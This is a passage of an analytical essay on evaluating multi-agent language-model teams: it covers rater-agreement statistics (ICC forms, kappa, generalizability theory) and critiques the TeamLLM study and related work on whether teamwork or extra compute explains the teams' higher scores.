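So the agreement between the same two raters is 1, 0.71 or 0.29, depending on the measure. If both raters score every system, the strict one lowers all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same, so researchers may need only consistency. Severity matters much more if there is a pass mark, or if the strict rater scores one system and the lenient rater scores another.

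### Choosing a form of ICC

Shrout and Fleiss described six forms of the ICC in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), a standard reference on the subject, and later statisticians extended the list to ten. Besides agreement or consistency, researchers have to decide whether they want to know about one rater's score or the average of several. With k raters, the formula for absolute agreement becomes

ICC = A / [A + (R + E)/k]

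For the two island raters this is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. The higher figure is right for a study that averages both scores, but it would overstate how reliable a single rater is.

The form of the ICC also depends on which raters scored which answers. If each answer has its own raters, researchers can't separate how harshly each rater scores from the rest of the error, so they need a one-way ICC, which is 0.67 for the island scores. If the same raters score all the answers, a two-way ICC can separate harshness from the other error. Many large studies fall between these two cases because they divide the answers among overlapping groups of raters. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, extends the formulas to these incomplete designs.

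Ten Hove and colleagues also argue that researchers should almost never treat their raters as "fixed", meaning the only raters of interest. This applies to studies of model teams too, because readers want to know whether other people with the same training would give similar scores.

Because the ICC has so many forms, researchers can easily pick a flattering one. Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. By these labels, agreement between the island raters is moderate, good or excellent, depending on the form. Koo and Li apply the labels to the confidence interval, not the single estimate, and recommend at least 30 varied samples and three raters. They also ask researchers to report which form they used.

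Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating and comparing all three single-rater forms. If the one-way, agreement and consistency figures are nearly equal, the raters are about equally strict. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, as with the island's figures of 1 and 0.71, some raters are stricter than others and the one-way figure is misleading.

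The TeamLLM study reports an ICC of 0.58 before any adjustment. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of absolute agreement, but don't specify whether it is for one rater or the average of two. If it is for one rater, the ICC for the average would be about 0.73. If it is for the average, the ICC for one rater would be 0.41.

### A high correlation within one response

Wang and colleagues also report a Pearson correlation of 0.8534 between the two raters of the microplastics response. They describe the calculation in one place as comparing two raters' scores for the same response, and in another as using the ten responses that a pair of raters scored in a session.

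The published scores fit the first description. The rubric has 23 rows, from fluency in step 1 to development of the action plan in step 6. Wang and colleagues divided each score by the maximum for its row, so a 4 out of 5 and an 8 out of 10 both became 0.8. Correlating the two raters' scaled scores across the 23 rows gives 0.86. The small difference from 0.8534 could come from grouping some rows differently.

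This kind of correlation doesn't measure how harshly each rater scores. If the second rater had given half as many points on every row, their total would have been 58.5 instead of 117, and the correlation would still have been 0.86.

It also tends to be high because some rows nearly always get more points than others. Almost any rater, for example, will give a language model's response a larger share of the points for fluency than for originality. In this invented example, two raters score two responses on three dimensions, each out of 10:

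| Response and rater | Fluency | Detail | Originality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P, rater 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| Response P, rater 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Response Q, rater 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| Response Q, rater 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 |

The two raters prefer different responses, each by five points. Their scores still correlate at 0.99 within each response, because both raters gave the most points for fluency and the fewest for originality. To find out whether raters agree about which system is better, researchers have to correlate their scores across responses, using either one dimension at a time or the total score.

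In the microplastics response, the raters also agreed much more on some qualities than on others, which the correlation over all 23 rows doesn't show. They gave the same score on 16 of the 23 rows, including most of the rows about form. On the six rows for the action plan, the correlation between their scores is exactly zero. The first rater's higher scores there were on different rows from the second rater's. Six rows are very few, but they are worth 35 points.

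Agreement on the scores for individual ideas varies even more by quality. Both raters accepted the same 15 ideas in steps 1 and 3, put each one in the same category and gave each one the same score for elaboration. Their originality scores matched for only 4 of the 15, a kappa of 0.10, which is barely better than chance. One response can't establish how well the fifteen raters agreed on originality in general, but this would be useful to know because originality is one of the two qualities on which the teams improved most.

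### Calling in a third rater

If the correlation for a response was below 0.7 (0.65 in practice), Wang and colleagues asked a third expert to reassess it and then adjusted the final scores. This process, which they call calibration, raised the correlation from 0.71 to 0.87 and the ICC from 0.58 to 0.84. They present these increases as evidence that calibration works.

The higher figures don't measure how closely raters agree when they work independently. The procedure changes the scores of the responses with the worst agreement, so agreement is almost certain to improve. Suppose seven responses each have a correlation of 0.85 and three each have 0.4, an average of about 0.72. If the adjustment raises those three to 0.9, the average becomes about 0.87, even though the raters are no better at scoring.

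Adding a third rater and keeping only the two closest scores can make raters appear to agree when they don't. If three people each pick a score between 0 and 10 at random, any given pair will differ by 3.3 points on average, but the two closest scores will differ by only 1.25.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they adjusted the scores or how many responses needed a third rater. Examiners who have two people mark each essay face the same choice, and there are several ways to settle a disagreement. Suppose the first two raters give a response 100 and 130 points, and the third gives it 125:

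| Rule | Final score |
|---|---|
| Average the first two | 115 |
| Average all three | 118.3 |
| Use the third rater's score alone | 125 |
| Average the two closest scores | 127.5 |

The highest and lowest results are 12.5 points apart, nearly as much as GPT-5 gained on average by working as a team. A difference of that size in one scenario would move a model's ten-scenario average by only 1.25 points, but frequent differences in the same direction would move it much more.

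Still, the adjusted scores may well be better than the original ones. The third rater may notice that somebody overlooked a duplicate or misread the rules for the grid. Another opinion also helps when nobody has made an obvious mistake, because averaging partly cancels out individual quirks. If one rater's ICC is 0.58, the average of three raters has an ICC of about 0.81, which is a real improvement in the scores.

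The weakness is in how Wang and colleagues chose the responses to reassess. Their rule wouldn't flag responses P and Q above, or a response where one rater had given half as many points as the other on every row. If two raters make the same mistake, they agree, so no third rater checks their work.

The figures from before calibration, 0.71 and 0.58, therefore better show how closely two trained raters agree. To measure how consistent the adjusted scores are, researchers would need to run the whole procedure twice on a sample of responses, with different raters each time, and compare the final scores.

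### Voting and discussion

Raters can also settle disagreements by voting, or by talking until they agree. Zhuge and colleagues used both methods with the three evaluators who judged software against the DevAI requirements. The evaluators first discussed basic standards, then worked separately with minimal instructions, because the researchers wanted to see how much people differ in ordinary conditions.

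The 10 to 30 percent disagreement between pairs of evaluators is hard to interpret without allowing for chance agreement, because most requirements were not met. If two people each marked a random 22 percent of requirements as met, the share MetaGPT met in the final results, they would agree 66 percent of the time. Kappa would then be 0.71 at 90 percent agreement but only 0.13 at 70 percent.

After the first round of about 58 hours, the evaluators spent another 28.5 hours discussing their judgments until they reached a consensus on every requirement. Zhuge and colleagues then calculated how often the original judgments differed from that consensus:

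| System judged | Average evaluator | Best evaluator | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 10.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-Pilot | 15.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| OpenHands | 14.3% | 10.1% | 5.7% |

A simple vote among the three evaluators came closer to the consensus than the best single evaluator did. One evaluator disagreed with the consensus on almost 24 percent of the requirements for GPT-Pilot, but the other two could outvote that evaluator in many of those cases.

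The discussion changed the majority's verdict on about 61 of the 1,095 judgments and took nearly half an hour of people's time per changed verdict. That time may be worth spending when a single requirement decides whether a system passes a task, but for comparing average scores, the majority vote alone would have given almost the same result in two thirds of the time.

The same three evaluators produced the consensus, so it is not an independent check on their individual judgments. Zhuge and colleagues argue that if the consensus is closer to the truth, the majority vote should match it better than any one evaluator does, and they find that it does. But this would also happen if the person in the minority usually gave in during the discussion, which would produce agreement without making the judgments more accurate.

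Zhuge and colleagues give two reasons why evaluators disagreed. Sometimes one of them missed something, such as an error message that revealed a small but serious bug. Discussion is likely to help here, because a colleague can point to the evidence. At other times they disagreed about how to interpret an ambiguous requirement. Discussion can produce a shared interpretation, but another group might settle on a different one. It would be more useful to write the chosen interpretation into the rubric for later raters to follow.

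One recommendation is to settle disagreements by discussion in small panels, because a vote among three raters can easily go wrong, and by majority vote in panels of more than five. If each rater is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 6 percent of the time in a panel of three and about 3 percent in a panel of five. Raters with the same training may share blind spots, though, and extra votes don't correct those.

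KAAC, by contrast, forbids evaluators in its school contest to discuss booklets with one another. This keeps their judgments independent, but they can't point out what a colleague has missed. Researchers can get both benefits by recording independent scores before the discussion, as Zhuge and colleagues did.

### Low agreement on similar answers

Low agreement doesn't always mean that raters gave very different scores. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI produces better analysis plans for lung-cancer research when it has access to a package of instructions and tools for medical research. The task was to find a set of genes that predicts which patients respond to immunotherapy. The researchers work for AIPOCH, the company whose package they tested.

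Two experts rated all 21 outputs from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had produced them. The 12 outputs made with the package averaged 5.50 for overall quality, and the 9 made without it averaged 5.11. This difference of 0.39 was smaller than the average gap of 0.67 between the two experts' ratings of the same output.

A gap of 0.67 on a seven-point scale is not very large, but the ICC was −0.15. The ICC is defined as a share of variation, and Liljequist and colleagues explain that its true value can't be negative in their model, but an estimate from a small sample can be, by chance. Yao and colleagues add that this can happen when the outputs differ very little compared with the raters' disagreement. Here, the experts apparently saw most outputs as similar in quality and didn't agree on which were slightly better.

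The difference of 0.39 is smaller than the experts' disagreement of 0.67, which is a reason for caution but doesn't rule out a real benefit. The 0.67 is for single ratings, whereas the 0.39 comes from averages over many outputs, in which some of the disagreement cancels out. Both experts also rated every output, so a strict expert would have lowered both averages by the same amount. The confidence interval for the difference is a better guide. It runs from −0.04 to 0.90, so the package may have helped a lot or not at all.

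The result for methodological quality is weaker than its difference of 0.47 (interval 0.12 to 0.95) suggests, because the experts' ICC for it was only 0.02. There is hardly any sign that they were responding to the same strengths and weaknesses. Yao and colleagues reasonably treat the whole study as a reason to run a larger one.

In a second medical study, *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agreement depended heavily on which quality the experts were rating. Three maternal-health experts used a three-level scale to rate a chatbot's answers to questions from pregnant women in India. Of the 59 answers, 18 were rated by all three experts, 25 by two and 16 by one, so the researchers calculated kappa for each pair of experts on the answers both had rated.

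They used a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. In their quadratic version, being two levels apart costs four times as much as being one level apart. These were the results:

| Quality | Weighted kappa | Range across pairs | Average distance from the other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Fit to the local context | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.60 | 0.27 |
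| Communication | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.19 | 0.41 |

Communication covered readability, flow and tone, and Jha and colleagues attribute its low kappa to how subjective these qualities are. Two doctors may agree that a warning about bleeding is medically right but disagree about whether it would frighten the reader. Even so, an expert's score for communication was within half a point of the other experts' average in 72 percent of cases.

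Kappa can be low even when the scores are this close because the scale is so short. Jha and colleagues explain that small but regular differences in how experts treat borderline answers can lower kappa a lot without moving the scores far apart. The chatbot also did fairly well, averaging 1.32 for correctness on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), so many answers must have scored at or near the top. When nearly all answers deserve the same score, raters would often agree by chance, so even a few disagreements lower kappa a lot.

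Studies of model teams should report how well experts agree on each quality, not just overall, along with the typical difference between their scores. Experts may agree well on whether a plan contains errors but hardly at all on whether it is well written or original. If a team's advantage comes mainly from a quality on which experts disagree, a different group of experts might not find that advantage.

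### Dividing variation among systems, tasks and raters

The ICC separates variation between answers from variation between raters, but an answer's score also depends on which system wrote it and for which task. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced in 1963, can also separate the variation due to systems and tasks. Ten Hove and colleagues use it as the basis for choosing an ICC.

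The theory treats each score as one sample from all the scores that researchers could have collected, with other raters, other tasks or on other days. It calls these conditions facets. Some differences are the point of the study, such as those between systems. The rest are a nuisance that researchers would like to average out. In a study where every rater scores every system on every task, the variation has seven parts:

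| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One model writes better plans than another |
| Task | A scenario about toys is easier than one about disease |
| Rater | One rater is stricter |
| System and task | A model is unusually good at one scenario |
| System and rater | A rater likes one model's style |
| Task and rater | A rater is strict about a subject they know well |
| Everything else | A lucky answer, or a tired rater |

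The total variance is the sum of seven parts. Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate the size of each part, then use the estimates in a decision study to work out how many raters and tasks they need.

Wang and colleagues published final scores for ten models on ten scenarios, which is enough for a rough version of the first study. For the models working alone, the variance is about 79 between models, 36 between scenarios and 36 for everything left over, so differences between models account for about half of the total. The leftover variance has at least three sources, which the published averages can't separate: some models suit some scenarios, raters disagree, and a model may do better or worse when it repeats a task.

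A decision study can use the same numbers. All ten models faced the same scenarios, so the difficulty of a scenario doesn't affect their ranking, and only the leftover variance counts as error. With n scenarios, the share of variance that reflects real differences between models is

79 / (79 + 36/n)

This value is 0.69 for one scenario, 0.87 for three and 0.96 for ten. Ten scenarios are therefore enough to separate strong models from weak ones, even though two raters often disagree about a single response. They can't separate models with similar averages, because by this estimate the averages of two equally good models would typically differ by two or three points. Three of the ten models had averages between 118.6 and 118.75.

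If Wang and colleagues had time for twice as many ratings, they could use four raters per response or twenty scenarios. More raters would reduce only the part of the leftover variance that comes from raters, which would help very little if that part is small. More scenarios would reduce every part of the leftover variance through averaging, so they are probably the better choice if someone can write them.

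By the same reasoning, the way Wang and colleagues organised the scoring could have biased their comparison of teams with solo models. Each session covered all ten models under a single condition, so a strict pair of raters would lower all ten scores without distorting the comparison between models. But a model's team and solo responses were scored in different sessions. If a lenient pair scored the teams and a strict pair scored the same models working alone, some of the teams' advantage would come from the difference in severity.

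Wang and colleagues don't report whether the same pair scored a scenario under every condition. Over ten scenarios and many pairs, differences in how harshly raters score may largely cancel out. The high correlations can't confirm this, because a correlation can be high even when one rater consistently scores lower than the other. The safest design would give one pair of raters all 30 responses to a scenario, unlabeled and in mixed order. At the raters' usual pace, each would need 12.5 to 15 hours per scenario.

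## Does a higher score show that teamwork helped?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their scores that working as a team improves a language model's performance on multi-step tasks. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The teams' answers scored higher than the same models' answers alone.
2. Raters applied the same standard to both.
3. The two conditions differed only in teamwork.
4. What happened in these ten scenarios would also happen in others.

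The published scores show that the teams did better, winning 85 of the 100 comparisons (ten models in each of ten scenarios), losing 13 and tying two. Their average lead was 14 points out of 186. Whether the other premises hold depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the study.

### Did raters apply one standard?

Raters always scored a model's team and solo answers in separate sessions, so if some raters were stricter than others, the difference could look like an effect of teamwork.

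Suppose one pair of raters is lenient and gives every response 5 points more than the average of many raters would, while another pair is strict and gives 5 points less. The strict pair happens to score the solo answers and the lenient pair the team answers. The gap in severity is 10 points:

| Model and raters | Alone | As a team | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, average of many raters | 112 | 116 | 4 |
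| Model X, strict pair then lenient pair | 107 | 121 | 14 |
| Model Y, average of many raters | 120 | 118 | −2 |
| Model Y, strict pair then lenient pair | 115 | 123 | 8 |

Model X's gain looks more than three times as large as it is, and model Y seems to gain from teamwork that made it slightly worse. If the pairs swapped sessions, X would appear to lose 6 points and Y 12.

This could have happened in the TeamLLM study. Ten scenarios under three conditions make 30 batches of ten responses, and two raters scored each batch. The fifteen raters therefore scored an average of four batches each, which fits the reported three to five sessions per rater. Each scenario could have had the same two raters for its team and solo answers. But those two can't also have scored the teams without roles for every scenario, because some raters would then have needed six sessions.

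There are some good replies to this worry. Wang and colleagues trained all the raters on the same example and hid the models' names, so raters couldn't simply favour a model they liked. (The score sheet does show a response ID, and Llama 4 Scout has the number 06 in all three of its published examples. A rater might have learned to expect weak answers from number 06, but this would distort comparisons between models more than the comparison between teams and solo models.)

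Rater severity also can't explain why some models gained more than others. In the invented example, X gains 6 points more than Y whichever raters score them, because a lenient pair raises both by the same amount. In the real study, GPT-4o gained 17 points more than kimi-k2, and a shift common to all ten models can't have produced that difference. But such a shift could have inflated both gains. If it added 5 points to every model's gain, kimi-k2 would have gained almost nothing without it.

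The average gain in each scenario gives some idea of how large these shifts might be:

| Scenario | Average gain | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 | 17.70 | 9 |
| FS2 | 27.85 | 10 |
| FS3 | 14.95 | 9 |
| FS4 | 4.40 | 7 |
| FS5 | 21.40 | 10 |
| FS6 | 13.45 | 10 |
| FS7 | 5.85 | 6 |
| FS8 | 9.40 | 6 |
| FS9 | 15.80 | 9 |
| FS10 | 9.50 | 9 |

If each model's gain varied independently of the others, these averages would have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 3 points, but it is about 7. Something that affected all ten models at once must have raised the gains in some scenarios and lowered them in others. It may have been the raters, or teamwork may help more with some scenarios. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because each scenario had only one team session and one solo session.

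If raters were assigned at random, differences in their severity are unlikely to explain the whole 14 points. If the two pairs of raters typically differed by 10 points on a scenario, sometimes in the teams' favour and sometimes against them, these differences would mostly cancel out over ten scenarios, leaving an error of about 3 points in the average (10/√10).

A cause that favoured the teams every time would not cancel out. For example, raters might become more generous with practice, which would favour the teams if the solo sessions came first. Wang and colleagues don't report whether they did. They call the scoring double-blind and say they hid the models' names, but they don't say whether raters could tell which condition they were scoring.

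Originality is a special case because raters judged it partly by comparing the ten responses in a session. If they had judged it only by comparison, the average originality score would have been about the same in every session, and the teams could not have gained as a group. They did gain, so either the raters also used a standard that carried over between sessions, or the raters in the team sessions were more generous.

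### What else differed besides teamwork?

A team in the TeamLLM study gets far more chances to improve its answer than a model working alone. The warm-up takes four model calls, one for each role, and each of the six steps takes five, because the Co-Ordinator speaks twice, for a total of 34. The solo model presumably makes one call per step, or six.

Extra calls to a language model can raise the score without any teamwork, because they let the model revise. A person who rereads and rewrites a plan will usually do better than one who hands in a first draft, and a single model could revise its own work in the same way.

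The instructions also differed. The Plant was told to offer "creative, even unconventional ideas" and challenge conventions, and the Implementer had to make sure that the answer was realistic. The solo model's general instructions were only to read the scenario, follow the steps and write clearly in Chinese. Both conditions received the same description of each step, which included no request for original ideas either. But the rubric gives up to 32 points for originality, so the teams received a hint about the scoring that the solo models did not. A single model told to be original might have closed part of the gap.

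The teams without roles were Wang and colleagues' attempt to separate these influences. This is an ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributed. These teams scored lower than the teams with roles and higher than the solo models. The total gain therefore divides into two parts:

team with roles − alone = (team without roles − alone) + (team with roles − team without roles)

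Wang and colleagues attribute the last part to the diverse perspectives that human team roles provide. But removing the roles also removes their instructions, including the Plant's call for unconventional ideas, so this part may reflect the wording of the instructions more than the division of labour. The temperature may also have changed, because the published settings list one for each role and one for the solo model, but none for the team without roles.

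The middle part, the lead of a team without roles over a solo model, is harder to interpret because it combines any gain from the copies reading each other's messages with any gain from extra drafts and computing alone. The ablation has no condition that separates the two, so although it gives good evidence that the role instructions matter, it gives hardly any that discussion does.

### Single models with the same budget

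Researchers can separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra computing by giving the single model as much computing as the team. This sometimes reverses the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies of model teams, including one by Choi and colleagues that used questions with known answers. On average, a single model got 67.0 percent right in one attempt, and five copies that debated got 71.5 percent. But a majority vote among the five copies' first answers, taken before the debate, got 74.7 percent, so debating was about 3 points worse than not debating.

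Across the nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and the study also reported a vote or similar combination of several attempts. In 53 of them, the team did not beat that combination. Most of those 53 leads over a single attempt were small enough to be chance, so better statistics would also have ruled out many of them. The nine studies aren't a random sample, and six are sceptical audits, so these numbers can't show how often teamwork helps in general.

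*PACE* also requires a team to beat a single-model method that used at least as many resources before researchers can conclude that the team's discussion helped. They can conclude that it didn't help if a single-model method matches the team while using no more resources than the team did. By this rule, the TeamLLM scores can't show that discussion helped, because the solo models used fewer calls.

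Counting calls understates what a team uses, because its members also read each other's messages. Computing is usually measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each agent reads the others' latest messages before it replies. If r is the share of tokens in a single answer that the model writes rather than reads, the debate uses as many tokens as

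KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. For five agents and three rounds this is 15 + 40r. If the model writes a fifth of the tokens, the debate costs as much as 23 separate answers, although it involves only 15 calls. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with a small open model, a debate of this size used about as many tokens as 22 answers. Its accuracy was 1.5 points below that of voting with many separate answers, with a margin of error of 5 points either way.

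As a placebo, the agents in some debates in that experiment also received messages about a different question, cut to the same length as the real ones. They got 55.0 percent right, compared with 56.7 percent for agents that read real messages. So most of what the debate achieved didn't depend on the content of the agents' messages.

Majority voting doesn't work for open-ended answers such as ocean clean-up plans, because no two will be identical. For these, *PACE* recommends comparing the team with several independent drafts and one further call that merges them into a final answer. This comparison would be easy to add to the TeamLLM study. The team uses five calls per step, so the single model could write four drafts and use the fifth call to merge them, with a length limit so that both conditions use the same number of tokens. If the team still scored higher, its discussion would have added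 something beyond the benefit of having several drafts.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion when every member has the same information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set it out with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

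I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Messages written from a text can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The four TeamLLM roles all read the same scenario, so the Monitor Evaluator has no facts that the Plant lacks.

However, this is a statement about an ideal reader, and a language model may overlook something in a long text that a critic then points out. The inequality therefore doesn't show that a team will do worse than a single model in practice. A plan for a floating laboratory also has no single correct answer Y.

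Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require several facts to be combined, with short known answers. They gave single agents and five kinds of teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. One design, "parallel roles", resembles TeamLLM: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work on the question separately, and another call combines their results. These are the average shares of correct answers over four models and two sets of questions:

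| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models barely reason, so the teams' lead there means little. At 1,000 tokens the single agent is ahead by 3 or 4 points, and with a generous limit the three are practically equal. The single agent also used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams. The limit didn't cover the tokens that agents read or the final answers, so the teams may have used more computing in total and still didn't do better.

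The teams did better when Tran and Kiela damaged the text. With 70 percent of it replaced by random words, a team that worked through the question in stages clearly beat the single agent. Splitting up the work may help when a model struggles to find what matters in a confusing text. The TeamLLM scenarios are about a page long and clearly written, so this advantage probably doesn't apply to them.

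The evidence from creative tasks is more favourable to discussion. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked teams of models for ideas on six problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste or how to cope with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five trained judges rated each idea for novelty and usefulness. The researchers rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1, then multiplied them to get a creativity score.

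Single copies of GPT-4.1 averaged 0.253. Teams of GPT-4.1 that proposed and rated ideas without discussing them did worse, at 0.212. Teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones reached 0.308. The number of tokens explained almost none of the differences between ways of discussing, and those differences remained when Hu and colleagues adjusted for it. A statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than giving every system the same token budget, but it suggests that the form of the discussion matters and not just its length.

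Discussion made much less difference to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Teams using o3 at its high reasoning setting averaged between 0.322 and 0.345 with or without discussion. A model that already criticises its own ideas as it reasons may benefit less from criticism by other models. Most of today's strongest models reason in this way, so the o3 result is more relevant to them than the GPT-4.1 result.

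Hu and colleagues also gave some GPT-4.1 teams personas based on descriptions of real people with different styles of thinking. These teams were no more creative than teams without personas (0.267 and 0.269). Their ideas were more useful but less novel. TeamLLM's roles tell each copy what job to do, which personas don't, so this result doesn't contradict the ablation. But it makes it less likely that a variety of characters helped TeamLLM, and more likely that the specific instructions did.

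### From ten scenarios to other tasks

Wang and colleagues checked each model's gain with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which estimates how likely such a result would be by chance. The test ranks a model's ten differences by size, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and then adds up the ranks of the losses.

Kimi-k2's team scored lower than the solo model in three scenarios, by 4.5, 7.5 and 21.5 points. In size, these are the third, fourth and ninth smallest of its ten differences, so their ranks sum to 16 out of a possible 55. If teamwork made no difference, each scenario would be as likely to produce a gain as a loss, and a result at least this lopsided would occur about 28 percent of the time. Kimi-k2's average gain could therefore easily be luck.

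GPT-5's team won all ten scenarios. If each scenario were a coin toss, there would be 1,024 possible outcomes, and all ten tosses would match in only two of them, a probability of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. This is the lowest probability ten scenarios can give, however large the gains.

Running ten tests makes a false alarm more likely. If teamwork never helped and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of the ten models would pass at the 0.01 level by luck would be about 10 percent. Seven models passed, so this isn't a serious problem here. A common safeguard divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. Six of the seven models still pass, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowly misses with a p-value of 0.006.

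The bigger problem is that the tests aren't independent. All ten models shared the same two sessions in each scenario, so a lenient pair of raters would have raised all ten models' scores. In FS2, for example, every model gained at least 12 points. If the raters who scored the teams there were lenient, they would have favoured the teams in all ten tests. Seven significant results are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if they came from seven separate studies.

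It is safer to treat each scenario as one observation and use the ten averages in the table of gains. All ten are positive, with a mean of 14.0 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 9 to 19. The overall lead is therefore very unlikely to be luck, even allowing for shared sessions, though it could still arise if the scoring consistently favoured the teams.

The interval applies only to scenarios like these ten, which all come from the same school programme, follow the same six steps and reward long lists of ideas. Wang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their roles and procedure would suit other tasks.

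Other research gives strong reasons to expect different results elsewhere. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams in 260 combinations of model, team and task, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than the single agent. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent.

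They attribute this to how easily a task can be divided. Several agents can look into different parts of a company's finances at the same time. In the game, dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent with too little to follow a long chain of moves, and information gets lost in the messages between them. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, teams also lost to a single copy that could see everything. Like the game, the TeamLLM task has steps that depend on each other, but within a step the team mostly lists and improves ideas, which is fairly easy to divide. So its teams may well have had a real advantage that would disappear in a task with a longer chain of decisions and no lists to make.

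### Comparing two answers side by side

In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, a study of a Korean health chatbot, Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) avoided the problem of severity by having two raters compare answers directly. The researchers wrote 120 questions that each contained two to four requests, such as to review someone's blood pressure over several years, judge whether it is worrying and suggest changes to their habits. For each question, the raters saw the team's answer and the single agent's answer side by side, in random order and without labels, and chose the better one.

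A strict rater judges both answers strictly, so strictness can't favour either one. One rater chose the team's answer for 80 of the 120 questions (66.7 percent) and the other for 82 (68.3 percent). They made the same choice for 110 questions without discussing their judgments, a kappa of 0.810. The confidence interval for the first rater's preference is 58 to 75 percent, well above the 50 percent that guessing would produce.

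This is stronger evidence than TeamLLM's that raters preferred the team's answers, but weaker evidence that teamwork was the reason. For the "single agent" answers, the software picked one request from each question and passed it to one specialised agent, rather than asking a general model to answer the whole question. The questions needed an average of 2.3 agents each, so the single agent covered only about a third of the work that the researchers had marked as necessary. A final editing step polished the text but couldn't fill in what was missing. The team's agents answered their own parts separately, without talking to each other, and the software combined the results.

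The raters were therefore often comparing a complete answer with a partial one. That comparison is useful to a company choosing between these two versions of its product, but it is weak evidence of whether several agents are better than one model that receives the whole question.

The budgets differed too. The team made 1.7 times as many calls to language models and cost twice as much per question, and its answers were 34 percent longer. In the 22 pairs of answers with similar lengths, one rater preferred the team's answer 13 times and the other 11 times, close to an even split. But 22 pairs are too few to show that length explains the preference. Even a rater who generally preferred the team's answers two thirds of the time at similar lengths could easily choose them in only 13 of 22 pairs.

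The two raters were quality-assurance staff at the company that makes the chatbot and had no medical training. They could judge whether an answer was clear and dealt with every request, but they might easily have missed bad advice. The 120 questions also drew on only five invented health records, so they are less varied than a reader might expect from a set that size.

### A fairer test of TeamLLM

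Researchers could rule out most of these alternative explanations with no more rating work than Wang and colleagues did. If they used five models instead of ten, they could run each model twice under each condition and still have only 300 responses to rate. The second run would show how much a model's score varies between runs under the same condition.

The three conditions could be a team with roles, a team without roles, and a single model that writes several drafts and merges them. All three should use about the same number of tokens, counting what the models read and write. The original solo condition, with one attempt per step, shows what people get with the fewest tokens, but it can't show that discussion helps, so it is the one to drop if raters' time is short.

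The same two raters should score all 30 responses to a scenario. Every session should shuffle the three conditions, and each response should get a new random ID. Raters would then judge originality by comparing team ideas with solo ideas.

Hu and colleagues used much the same approach. They mixed the ideas from people and from models in one random order, which all five judges followed. They also had a language model rewrite every idea in the same plain style at about 100 words, so that judges wouldn't reward length or fancy vocabulary. Rewriting would not work for TeamLLM, because the rubric gives points for detail, but a word limit for every step would serve the same purpose.

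Researchers should calculate the difference between conditions within each scenario and treat the ten scenarios as ten observations, however many models and runs each one includes. They should also choose the main comparison before seeing any scores. Hu and colleagues registered their hypotheses and planned tests in advance, but they compared single agents with each model's best-performing kind of team. Picking the highest of several averages favors kinds of team that scored well by chance, so that comparison probably overstates the teams' lead.

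Finally, every condition should include the same advice about what makes a good answer. If the Plant is told to offer unconventional ideas, the single model should be told to do so too.

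## What ratings say about how dependably a system works

A fair comparison can show that a team's answers were better than a single model's on the runs raters saw. Anyone who wants to use the team also needs to know how often it produces a bad answer, and whether an answer raters liked would work in practice.

### One run for each scenario

Even when raters agree closely about a plan, the system may write a much worse one the next time it gets the same scenario.

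Wang and colleagues collected 300 responses with no repeats, since each model worked through each scenario only once under each condition. Kimi-k2's team scored 134 in the first scenario and 107.5 in the seventh. The ten teams averaged 131 in the seventh, so it wasn't hard for teams in general. Kimi-k2 may be bad at that kind of scenario or may just have had a bad run.

A second run would help to separate these explanations. In this invented example, two teams get the same scores in their first runs:

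| Team and scenario | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team X, scenario 1 | 130 | 128 |
| Team X, scenario 2 | 110 | 112 |
| Team Y, scenario 1 | 130 | 110 |
| Team Y, scenario 2 | 110 | 130 |

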